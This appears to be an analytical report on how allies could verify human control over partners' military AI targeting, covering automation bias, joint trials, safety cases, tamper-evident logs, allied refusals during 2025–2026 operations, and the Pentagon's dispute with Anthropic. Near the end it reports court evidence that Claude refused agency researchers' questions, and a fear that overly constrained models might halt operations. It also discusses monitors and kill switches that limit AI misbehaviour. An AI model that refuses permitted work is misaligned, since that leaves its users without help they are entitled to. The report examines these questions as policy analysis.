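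Other research suggests that experts are less credulous in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. AI advice can also help people in a hurry. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 35 medical providers were more likely to make correct decisions about trauma patients with AI information and recommendations than without AI support.

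Reviewers may still stop paying attention. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After three weeks of good recommendations, an officer has little reason to expect that the next recommended target is a school. Officers may therefore become more likely to approve recommendations out of habit as the program improves.

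An ally could test for this by planting false targets in an exercise, such as a grain store labelled as a missile depot, and counting how many the officers reject. It would need to plant many, because officers who catch all 20 false targets could still be missing up to 14 per cent of such targets in general, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Catching 100 out of 100 would lower that limit to 3 per cent. Officers who expect false targets will also look harder than they would in a war, so the test would probably overstate the share they would catch in one.

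### Testing the system together

Joint testing is the best way to find out whether a person can stop a system, and some of the agreements it requires already exist. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists 11 countries that had bilateral test and evaluation agreements with the United States, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Norway. These agreements allow a country to pay to use another's test sites, to test systems jointly, and to send staff to work there. Stanley-Lockman argues that allies have more reason to trust a system that performs predictably at an unfamiliar site. Allies can use such tests to certify systems if they agree on what counts as a pass.

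Australia, Britain and the United States have held the best-known joint trials of military AI, under their AUKUS security partnership. In April 2023 they flew drones running jointly developed models over England and exchanged models between their aircraft, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). Breaking Defense reports that teams from all three countries worked together on the models and on test and evaluation. A later trial used drones that let a human operator locate, disable and destroy ground targets, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*.

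The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes how the partners controlled each other's autonomous systems in October 2024. Operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. A host could ask for something similar, so that its own officer could recall any drone that took off from its runway without relying on the ally's abort button. The ally would have good reasons to hesitate, though, because the host, or an enemy who broke into the link, might recall a drone in the middle of a battle.

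These official accounts include a lot about speed and data exchange, but not how quickly operators could abort a mission or how many wrong identifications they caught. The UK Government says that AUKUS develops the technology in a way that ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control", but publishes no measurements. The trials are good evidence that close allies will open their systems to one another, but weak evidence that anyone has used this access to verify human control.

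Any test result also applies mainly to conditions like those of the test. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also worry about chatbots that companies advertise for tasks ranging from identifying enemy units to sending commands to a drone. If nobody has defined what the tool is for, testers can't know when they have finished.

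### Putting the argument in writing

The ally could also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For the drones on the airfield, the main claim might be that no drone can attack without an officer's approval. Supporting claims would cover the software, the radio link and the officers' training, each with test results attached. The host's engineers could then look for the weakest part of the argument without taking a drone apart.

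The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) says that a senior official must be satisfied that foreign AI that Britain uses meets British policy, and it requires a written statement of ethics assurance. The standard is weaker for AI that Britain gives to a partner, where the official should be satisfied "as far as possible" that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The directive is also, in its own words, an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Its rule on foreign AI appears to cover systems that British forces use, but not an American drone that only takes off from a British runway.

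The British Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) describes what a convincing safety case for AI should contain. It recommends models that stay fixed after training and operate only within defined conditions. It also suggests adding monitors, built with traditional software, that limit what the overall system can do if the AI misbehaves. Manual overrides and kill switches may be necessary where the safety evidence for a drone falls short. The regulator accepts that nobody can test an AI system in all foreseeable conditions.

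A safety case can fail when its assumptions about people stop being true. The ally may have written it for a headquarters where three officers share 50 targets a day. If the campaign later produces 500 a day, the argument about human control may no longer hold, even if the software works as before. The British directive requires staff to re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context of use changes. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* proposes a method for this, in which designers record their assumptions about how people will interact with a system and revise the evidence as conditions change. A host could ask the ally for each revision.

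### A seat in the room

A partner could also place its own officers in the ally's targeting cell. They could ask a reviewer why she approved a target, see which images she looked at, and notice whether her commander gets irritated when she rejects one. This gives the most direct evidence of whether reviewers have a real chance to say no.

Coalition headquarters already include partner officers who hold red cards, but these officers mainly decide what their own country's forces will do. An observer checking for human control would instead have to watch how another country's staff make decisions about that country's own weapons, and she would bring her own country's standards. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that Australian soldiers' duties to their allies and to Australian law are compatible but "not interchangeable".

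One observer can't see much of a large operation. If 20 teams each work three shifts and together handle a thousand targets a day, an officer who sits with one team for one shift will see about 17 of them. Reviewers may also take more care while a foreigner is watching, and the host may ask her to leave when sensitive intelligence comes up. Her country could reduce the effect of being watched by choosing teams and shifts at random, but it could do little about her being asked to leave except count how often it happened.

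### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The host could check far more decisions if the ally kept a tamper-evident log. In a common design, the software calculates a short code from each entry, and every new entry includes the previous entry's code. If someone later changes an approval, all the codes after it stop matching. Every hour, the ally could send the host only the latest code, which would reveal nothing about the targets. If investigators later opened the log, the host could tell whether anyone had rewritten it.

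The log can't show that an entry was true when someone made it. An officer might lend a colleague his password, or click through a list without reading it. The ally might also leave a strike out of the log. The host can check for such omissions by comparing the number of logged strikes with the number of weapons that left its own airfield and did not come back.

A log might also show which software proposed a target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that could sign a certificate confirming that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Developers have released a limited version of this technology. But making the chips tamper-proof still poses major technical problems, and the ally being checked would own and hold them.

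### Conditions on data, and review after a strike

A partner that supplies a radar feed can attach conditions, for instance that the ally may use the data only for air defence or that a person must approve any strike based on it. Stanley-Lockman describes a partial precedent for such terms, annexes to American procurement agreements that list exactly which technical data the two countries may exchange. Those annexes cover research, but governments could write similar ones for operations.

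A condition on shared data gives the ally supplying it a right to ask questions, and grounds for cutting off the feed if the answers are bad, but it doesn't prove that humans control the recipient's systems. The condition can also get lost in transit if the software doesn't label the data with it. Mahoney, in The National Interest, asked how coalitions would manage when one country's AI passes its output to operators and analysts from others.

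A review after a strike compares the decision with what happened. After an American strike in Kabul killed the wrong people in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, according to War on the Rocks. A partner could take part in such reviews, starting from the log. It should ask for a random sample that includes apparently successful strikes, because otherwise it will mostly learn about mistakes too big to hide. It should also set a deadline, since the Dutch waited almost ten years for the committee's report on Hawija. But even a prompt review comes too late to save the people killed in the strike, and can only influence whether the partner lends an airfield next time.

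### Updates, secrets and models nobody can explain

A certificate applies only to the version that the testers examined, and military software is changing increasingly fast. In the AUKUS trial of June 2026, soldiers on Salisbury Plain launched up to six drones at a time to search woodland for targets, and teams refined the models between missions. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), a department scientist calls the ability to retrain models in the field and rapidly exchange them with partners a "real force multiplier". But retraining a model can also invalidate a certificate issued only a week earlier. The fixed models that the British aviation regulator prefers would be much easier to verify, but slower to adapt when an enemy changes its camouflage.

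*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* recommends tracking AI model versions in the same inventory that lists a system's other software components. As a compromise, allies could agree that the host will receive notice of each new version with the results of a standard set of tests, and require a full joint test only for larger changes. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as larger, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour without anyone changing the code.

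Secrecy limits nearly all of these methods. Stanley-Lockman warns that allies may hesitate to share test data because it reveals their systems' vulnerabilities. Even a willing government may be unable to share it, because most American defence contracts leave the rights to data with the contractor. To get round this, the host could supply its own test images and receive only the scores. The host would learn how often the program mistakes a grain store for a depot, and the ally would keep its code secret. This would work only if the ally ran the test honestly and on the version it flies.

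Some systems would remain hard to understand even if the ally revealed everything about them. The British defence ministry accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, so it relies heavily on testing overall performance. War on the Rocks points out that opaque reasoning also weakens review after a strike, because investigators can't trace a mistake to a bad assumption.

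The part of the program that recognises a missile launcher may be impossible to explain, but the part that waits for an officer's approval can be ordinary code, which the host's engineers could read and test. They could verify that a drone cannot attack without approval even if nobody understands why it suggested the target. The officer may not need to know the model's reasoning either, if she has a recent photograph and an independent intelligence report. If she has only the program's confidence score, she has little basis for refusing.

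### What allies can ask that rivals cannot

Researchers have proposed many ways for rival states to verify agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests saving AI systems' logs, interviewing people who work on a country's AI projects, and protecting whistleblowers. Such proposals have to account for governments that try to cheat. A rival is very unlikely to let foreign officers sit in its targeting cell during a war or practise taking control of its drones, but allies have allowed each other comparable access in headquarters and trials.

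Between allies, the more likely danger is that the operator sincerely believes its officers are in control when they are mostly approving what a program recommends. Planted errors, random visits and private conversations with junior staff would help reveal this, which a tamper-proof chip can't do, and they cost less. But the ally might resist these checks because they could embarrass it, even if it had nothing to hide from an enemy.

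Rivals have one advantage because each usually wants to inspect the other and can offer the same access in return. The ally hosting the drones may have no comparable system to offer for inspection. It can offer the use of its runway instead, so it should ask for inspection access before the drones arrive.

How an ally could check another's systems also depends on which ally is asking. The three AUKUS countries shared raw intelligence with one another long before they exchanged AI models. In 2021, Japan and South Korea, which both host American forces, had no test and evaluation agreement with the United States of the kind Stanley-Lockman describes.

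## Have allies withheld intelligence or bases since 2025, and was AI the reason?

In March 2026 Britain let the United States use two bases for its war against Iran, and British ministers later declined to say whether they had any part in checking the targets. Spain refused the use of its bases and airspace. In autumn 2025, several governments had reportedly limited the intelligence they gave the United States because it might help American forces destroy suspected drug boats. Allies will evidently withhold help from an American operation they object to. But the reasons they gave mostly concerned the legality of the strikes and of the war, so these disputes are weak evidence about whether an ally would withhold help over AI.

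### Intelligence for the boat strikes

In September 2025 the US military began blowing up boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs. Until then the US Coast Guard had stopped such boats, detained their crews and seized the drugs, with help from several allies. Britain keeps intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories and typically sent what they found to Joint Interagency Task Force South, a headquarters in Florida where partner countries have representatives. Once the strikes began, the US could use a report of a boat's position to attack the boat as well as to arrest its crew.

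*UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, CNN, 11 November 2025) reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats more than a month earlier. Bertrand's unnamed sources said British officials thought the strikes were illegal and didn't want to be complicit. The Trump administration argued that it was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels and could lawfully kill traffickers as enemy combatants.

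Neither government confirmed the report, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called it false. The British answers are harder to interpret. On 12 November Lord Coaker, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that Britain was not involved in the strikes and that their lawfulness was a matter for the United States. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes British parliamentary records, has the transcript in *Wednesday 12th November 2025* (2025). *Caribbean* (2025), on the same site, records another minister's reply to a written question about the suspension, which mentioned "extensive discussions with the US" on shared security aims. In December a third minister, Lord Hanson, told the Lords that Rubio and the British foreign secretary had "both dismissed recent reports", according to the site's *Thursday 11th December 2025* (2025).

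Hanson did not say which part of the reports was wrong. Britain could have withheld the positions of boats while the rest of its intelligence relationship with the United States continued, and a minister could then honestly deny a break. CNN's sources may also have exaggerated. The press reports of a British pause are credible but unconfirmed.

In the November debate Lord Beamish, who chairs parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, declined to discuss the case but reminded ministers of the Fulford principles. He said these bar Britain from sharing intelligence if someone is likely to be tortured or killed extrajudicially as a result. The government could cite this standing rule but still faced a political argument. Lord Callanan, a Conservative, asked whether a debate about drug smugglers was worth a threat to the Five Eyes relationship.

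The rule also concerns what will happen to the person, not how the ally chose the target. It would forbid sharing intelligence on an unlawful target even if an American officer had studied that target for a week. If a program had picked a target in a second and the strike was lawful, the rule as Beamish described it would not forbid sharing.

### Colombia, Canada and the Netherlands

Colombia announced its refusal publicly and abandoned it within days. On 11 November President Gustavo Petro ordered his security forces to suspend intelligence sharing with American agencies until the strikes stopped. *Colombia backtracks on intelligence sharing suspension with US* (Aranguren Hernández, 2025) reports that on 13 November his interior minister blamed the affair on a misinterpretation by the press and some senior officials. Colombia Reports' *Colombia walks back threat to end intelligence sharing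 with US* adds that the defence minister said Petro wanted a "continuous flow of information" with foreign agencies. Yet a week later Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, still named Colombia in a letter about countries that had limited sharing or intended to.

Colombia appeared to have plenty of leverage. Its officials claim that 85 per cent of the intelligence used by American interdiction task forces comes from Colombian sources. If that is roughly right, the United States could not easily have replaced it. But Colombia also depends on American help. Opposition politicians and former officers immediately warned that the suspension would hamper operations against armed groups inside Colombia, and Washington had already imposed sanctions on Petro in October. In the simple model, v was high and s was low, but q was small because Colombia would not accept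 the harm of refusing for long. Even during the row, the country's intelligence chief described sharing with the CIA as "completely fluid", according to Díaz in *Colombia spy chief says working ‘hand in hand’ with CIA despite row*.

Canada kept sharing intelligence with the United States, but on a condition. CNN's sources said Canada had told the United States not to use its intelligence to target boats, and would keep working with the Coast Guard. By March 2026, Canadian officials were describing the condition openly. CBC News' *Canada restricts drug boat intel from U.S. Navy's Caribbean airstrike operation* (2026) reports that the United States would get intelligence on boats Canadians had tracked only if it kept that intelligence from the naval forces carrying out the strikes.

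The first public statement in the Netherlands came in October 2025, when the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services gave a joint interview to the newspaper de Volkskrant. Peter Reesink, of the military service, confirmed that the Dutch "sometimes" no longer told the Americans things, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). Erik Akerboom, of the civilian service, said they now decided case by case and were alert to human rights violations and the politicisation of intelligence. Atlantic Council (2026) later attributed the human rights concern to Reesink, but Akerboom raised it. Both men linked their caution to what they saw as Trump's increasingly autocratic course, not to the boat strikes.

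Akerboom would not say what the Dutch had stopped sharing, so outsiders cannot judge how much the United States lost. Neither director could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reached the United States after the Dutch decided to share less.

Dutch members of parliament asked whether their government would follow Britain's reported example over the boat strikes. The foreign minister answered on 18 December that the United States had promised not to use information gathered jointly for the Florida task force in its own strikes (Tweede Kamer, 2025). He added that a treaty allows American surveillance flights from Curaçao, a Dutch island near Venezuela, only if they are unarmed and part of joint operations. The Dutch navy later stopped helping with anti-drug operations in international waters because of the strikes and kept its ships in territorial waters, according to Suriname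 Times' *Nederland schaalt anti-drugsoperaties met VS in Caribisch gebied af*.

### The strikes went on

Rubio told reporters on 12 November that no change had impeded Washington's ability to act, according to Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes* (2025). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the death toll supports his claim. The strikes had killed 76 people by the time of the CNN report and more than 150 by 10 March 2026, so about half the deaths came after the dispute became public.

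One likely explanation is that the American force in the Caribbean could find many boats without British or Canadian help. It reportedly exceeded 15,000 people by November and included the world's largest aircraft carrier. It may have found fewer boats than it would have with that help, but nobody outside the operation can count the ones it missed.

*Rubio Dismisses Criticism of U.S. Caribbean Strikes at G7 Meeting* (Psaledakis and Cheng, 2025) reports that Rubio also rejected European doubts about the legality of the strikes. Some American officers shared those doubts. Bertrand writes that Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded US forces in the region, offered to resign in October after questioning whether the strikes were lawful.

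Mexico may have had more success. According to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, it announced an arrangement with the United States under which the Mexican navy would intercept boats near the two countries' coasts, to prevent more lethal attacks there. If the arrangement worked as announced, Mexico limited the strikes in one area by offering to intercept the boats itself. Partners that supply only information usually can't make that offer, because it requires ships nearby.

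The Canadian and Dutch arrangements also depend on American good faith. If a Canadian ship reports a boat at noon and an American missile destroys it at three, Canada cannot tell from the wreckage whether the Americans found the boat with their own aircraft or someone in Florida passed on the Canadian report. Just Security doubts that diplomatic assurances lower the legal risk enough, since a state that hands over a boat's position knows what the United States might do with it. Keeping the ships at home, as the Dutch navy did, avoids the need for assurances but also ends the help with ordinary arrests.

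### Who refused what in the war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 involved contributions that are harder to replace. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, reportedly turned down an American request in late February to use Fairford and Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, for pre-emptive strikes. Drone Wars says he cited concerns about international law. On 2 March Starmer told parliament that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the first strikes and that Trump disagreed with the decision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd March 2026* (2026).

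By then Starmer had already agreed to a narrower use of British bases. On 1 March, after Iran had answered the first attacks by firing missiles across the region, he announced that American forces could use the bases to destroy Iran's missiles in their depots and launchers. He called this a "specific and limited defensive purpose" in the UK Government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026). According to The Irish Times' *Starmer’s cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment* (2026), he presented it as a second, separate American request, and British aircraft would not take part in the strikes.

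On 20 March the government expanded the permission to cover missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*. Orakhelashvili (2026), in *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*, saw the new American role as symmetrical with the earlier one.

Whether Britain gave way is a matter of interpretation. Drone Wars says Britain's position evolved under significant pressure. The government can reply that it applied the same principle to new facts, because Iran was now attacking countries that had taken no part in the war and endangering British citizens there. By 23 March Iran had attacked 12 countries and fired more than 3,500 missiles and drones, according to the defence statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd March 2026* (2026). Both accounts are probably partly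 true. A refusal based on the legality of a war can lapse within a day if the enemy's response strengthens the legal case for helping.

Lending the bases also carried the risk of entrapment that Snyder's theory suggests. On 20 March, the day the permission expanded, Iran launched two missiles towards Diego Garcia, but neither got close.

Other European governments refused more. Kent, in *Trump lashes out at Europe*, described the position for CNN at the end of March.

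| Country | What it refused | Reported ground |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Bases and airspace for any activity connected with the war | The war was illegal and unjust |
| Italy | A landing by US aircraft at a base in Sicily | The flights fell outside its treaty with the United States |
| France | Overflight by aircraft taking military supplies to Israel, according to Trump | None in Trump's account |
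| Poland | Moving its Patriot air-defence missiles | They were protecting NATO's eastern flank |

Spain's refusal was the simplest to apply because it covered bombers and cargo planes alike, while Italy's depended on the kind of flight. According to the Italian broadcaster RAI, the Americans sent their plan when the aircraft were already in the air, and Italian officials found they were not normal or logistical flights. Italy's defence ministry confirmed the reports. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, also said the war was outside the scope of international law, but the treaty gave her government a more routine reason to refuse. Italy's example suggests that a partner can refuse more easily when it has agreed in advance what a base is for.

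Poland, by contrast, kept its missiles because it needed them itself. It would presumably have done so however carefully American officers chose their targets, so a refusal like this gives the United States no reason to adopt any constraint.

Most of these governments still helped with defence. Several were willing to shoot down Iranian missiles or help to do so, but not to bomb Iran. Britain, France, Germany and Italy all sent air-defence assistance to the Gulf states. Canada's defence minister said his country had not taken part in the war and would not, though a researcher who tracks military flights questioned whether his wording obscured Canadian activity in the region, according to CJME.

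### Could Britain police its own limit?

Of these governments, Britain came closest to the imaginary airfield host, because it let the US use its bases but attached a condition. According to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*, Al Carns, a defence minister, said the permission covered attacks on missile facilities involved in strikes on regional allies, with decisions made case by case.

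To enforce this limit on the kind of target, Britain would have to know where each bomber was going. Even then, a missile depot may be a doubtful case if it holds both missiles that Iran could fire at Gulf cities and missiles that it keeps for its own air defence. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) warned that the distinction between defensive and other missions might be unrealistic in a theatre of war.

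One member of parliament asked whether Britain had a role in selecting and verifying the targets that the United States attacked from British bases. Carns replied on 13 April that he would not comment on foreign nations' military operations, for reasons of operational security, and he gave the same reply that day to a question about compliance with humanitarian law (Parallel Parliament, *Iran*, 2026). Two weeks later, another member asked how Britain monitored American use of the bases. Carns repeated that the agreement was for limited defensive action and did not describe a monitoring process (Parallel Parliament, *USA*, 2026). In late May, a member again asked what safeguards were in place (UK Parliament, 2026).

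Britain may have had good safeguards that it preferred not to discuss, such as officers in the American headquarters with access to each target file. In 1999 Tony Blair obtained a veto over targets for B-52s flying from Britain, and some of Starmer's ministers would know whether Starmer had anything similar. But parliament, and anyone else relying on the public answers, could not tell whether Britain had an effective check or only an American assurance.

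Human Rights Watch (2026) raised a further problem in a letter to the British attorney general, asking about possible British involvement in violations of the rules on how wars are fought. The letter left aside whether the war itself was lawful. A strike can satisfy Starmer's condition and still break those rules. For example, a mission to bomb a launcher would still count as "defensive" in the British sense if the bomb killed the families next door because nobody had checked the target since the previous week.

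### What the refusals cost, and how Washington answered

The United States started the war without British bases and made a narrower request after Iran retaliated. This is the best sign that an ally's refusal affected what American forces did. But the effect may have been small, because the condition applied only to aircraft using those bases, and American commanders could send aircraft from elsewhere against the rest of their targets.

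Associated Press' *Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases* (2026) reports that on 18 June Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told NATO defence ministers in Brussels that allies had put American troops at risk by denying them "predictable access, basing and overflight", and called this shameful. His anger is some evidence that the United States could not replace the bases without trouble, but it does not show how much harm the refusals did. To measure that, one would need to know how many missions the refusals delayed or cancelled, how much further the aircraft had to fly, and how many extra tankers they needed. A longer route might add an hour to a mission and change nothing else, or it might mean that a bomber flew once a day instead of twice.

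The possible consequences for the allies were clearer. On 31 March Trump told countries that had stayed out of the war that "the USA won't be there to help you anymore". Deutsch reported for Reuters that by April he had threatened to take the US out of NATO over its reluctance to join. In Brussels Hegseth announced the six-month review of American forces in Europe. He also said that American contributions to NATO's running costs, about $790 million in 2026, would depend on allies' defence spending.

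He did not formally make either measure a penalty for refusing bases. The review's outcome was to depend on how quickly Europeans took responsibility for their own defence. An ally that had refused access therefore couldn't know what consequences its refusal had brought, or whether granting it next time would protect it. Such vague threats may discourage some refusals, but they also weaken the reward for cooperating.

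Snyder's theory predicts that allies who fear abandonment will comply. The Baltic states fit, since Kent judged them unwilling to upset Trump while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Spain, which is far from Russia, refused everything. Italy fits the theory less well, because Meloni was one of Trump's closest partners in Europe and her government still turned the aircraft away. Riccardo Alcaro, an Italian analyst whom Kent interviewed, said the United States remained the main guarantee against an attack on a NATO member but that Europeans were starting to doubt it. If Europeans come to expect little protection whatever they do, a threat to withdraw it will have less effect.

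There is no sign here that the refusals ended the campaign or made it much more restrained. Six months after the first strikes, armed conflict had resumed and the two sides were not holding talks, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

### AI in the war, and in the allies' reasons

According to Summers in War on the Rocks, the Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude model, helped American forces generate and prioritise targets in Iran at a pace that would have been inconceivable five years earlier. His article is a commentary on oversight, not an official account of the campaign. He does not say how many targets the software proposed, how often officers rejected its proposals, or whether aircraft from Fairford struck any of them. His wording could describe software that found a launcher nobody had noticed, or software that sorted a list analysts had compiled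 years before.

The reported reasons for refusing were the legality of the war, the terms of a treaty and Poland's need for its own missiles. AI was not among them, although an ally could have had a reason to worry about its use in this war. Kamil Zwolski, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, told Kent that European governments called the war illegal because the UN had not approved it, Iran had not been about to attack, and nobody had consulted NATO. Having an American officer spend an hour reviewing every target would not resolve any of these objections.

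The decisions fit the stated reasons. Britain refused in late February and agreed on 1 March, and the obvious change between those dates was Iran's retaliation. If American targeting software had been the obstacle, Britain would probably have attached a condition about it, but the terms Carns described concerned only which sites the Americans could attack. Spain's ban would have stopped a bomber even if its crew had planned the raid without AI, and Canada's condition would protect a boat even if a sailor had spotted it without AI.

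Still, governments may have reasons they do not make public. The Dutch defence ministry does not discuss its intelligence exchanges in public, the British ministry would not discuss targeting, and Canada's minister cited security when he declined to say more. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders cannot know whether ministers took formal legal advice before limiting intelligence on the boats. An ally that distrusted Maven might well have said so privately and cited the law in public, since voters and courts already understand an objection to an illegal war. Criticising Maven would also be awkward for NATO members, because NATO bought a version in 2025. But a minister facing voters who dislike autonomous weapons could have gained from mentioning AI.

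The refusals make one condition of the original claim more believable, because they show that some allies will deny the United States things it wants, despite threats, when they think an operation is unlawful. Allies might react the same way if AI led to strikes they saw as plainly unlawful. But a constraint such as a ten-minute review concerns how a military fights, and an ally could fully support a war and still want the review. Testing whether that ally would refuse help over a missing review would require a case in which it accepted the purpose of the strikes and objected only to how the lead nation approved them.

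Britain was nearly in that position after 1 March. It had accepted the purpose, it controlled two valuable runways, and the Americans were reportedly using AI to help pick targets. It could have made a human check on each target a condition of using the runways. Starmer's government has not publicly said that it asked for one.

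## Are allied rules on human control becoming stricter or looser?

On balance, the limits that affect what forces can do with AI have become looser. Britain's requirements for human control in its own forces are less strict than many people would guess, and in 2026 British officials considered relaxing them. American officials could have asked about those requirements if Britain had insisted on a human check on each target before lending its runways to the United States. Also in 2026, the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept any lawful military use of their models and blacklisted one that refused. Governments took some steps toward stricter rules as well, mostly at the UN. The officials defending the looser limits mostly talk about enemies, not allies.

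### How much room do the policies leave?

American policy on autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. Its central rule, as given in The Cove, is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment well before an attack, and the directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target. A commander who understands a munition and chooses the area and time before launching it may have done enough. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before its development and again before forces receive it, unless it belongs to an exempt category, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

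Britain's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the system live or setting its limits beforehand. Under this policy, a British drone could already choose its own target if somebody had decided where, when and what it could attack. Drone Wars UK (2023) says the paper rests on a set of ethical principles and an informal ethics advisory panel, with members from the ministry, the armed forces, industry, universities and civil society.

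The UK's later *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* uses firmer language, saying that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". But this statement, like NATO's principle of responsibility, doesn't require the commander to have seen the target.

In 2022, Germany, France, the Netherlands and four other European states submitted a proposal to the UN talks. Governments would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest so that people keep appropriate control. The ban is strict, but it covers weapons that few commanders would want, since they could not direct them. France has drawn a similar line for its own forces. Its defence ministry's ethics committee advised in 2021 that the country should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but could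 use partly autonomous ones under certain conditions.

Australia has to work with several of these formulas for human control. An article in The Cove counts three among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. The article offers five draft procedures for Australian units because the army's formal doctrine does not yet include any. An Australian officer asked to authorise a strike within seconds may therefore have to work out whose formula applies.

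Wording this broad lets a military loosen its practice considerably without changing its policy. Contracts and software are therefore better evidence than official principles of whether human control is becoming stricter or looser.

### "Any lawful use"

The clearest change in 2026 was to American contracts. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration accepted the company's restrictions on use at the time. Claude became the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks.

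In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy memorandum requiring the department to put a standard "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days. Rosen connects this to a wider push to outpace China, even if safeguards are not fully in place. The memorandum treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

The clause removed the limits a supplier had added but left Directive 3000.09 and the law of war in force. No general rule of American law requires a person to approve each target, so without the supplier's terms an ally can rely only on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

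Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described the company's terms more broadly, saying they rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

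The talks failed in late February. Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label previously used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon planned to stop using the company's products within six months. It still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

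That last fact shows how little the two limits covered. An officer could have spent one minute on a target that Claude had helped rank without breaking either limit. The host with the ten-minute rule could not have learned from Anthropic's terms how long anyone looked at a target.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Armstrong's opinion column *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?* reports that OpenAI claimed its agreement contained substantially the same restrictions. In July, OpenAI published principles that bar the use of its technology under Pentagon contracts to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

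This is good evidence against the claim that the Pentagon removed every limit. But Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that the Pentagon's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Both accounts can be true if the difference is who decides whether a particular use breaks the limit. A ban on directing autonomous weapons restricts the Pentagon much less if the Pentagon decides what counts as an autonomous weapon.

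### Two courts and one blacklisting

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked two wider measures, President Trump's ban on the company across the federal government and an order in which Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to deal with it at all.

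On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

The majority had some evidence of refusals. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The two courts also interpreted different statutes. The statute before Lin required a bad motive by the supplier. The appeals court held that the statute before it did not, though the dissenting judge thought that it did.

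The evidence of a danger during battle was weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that the company had resolved the earlier refusals. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

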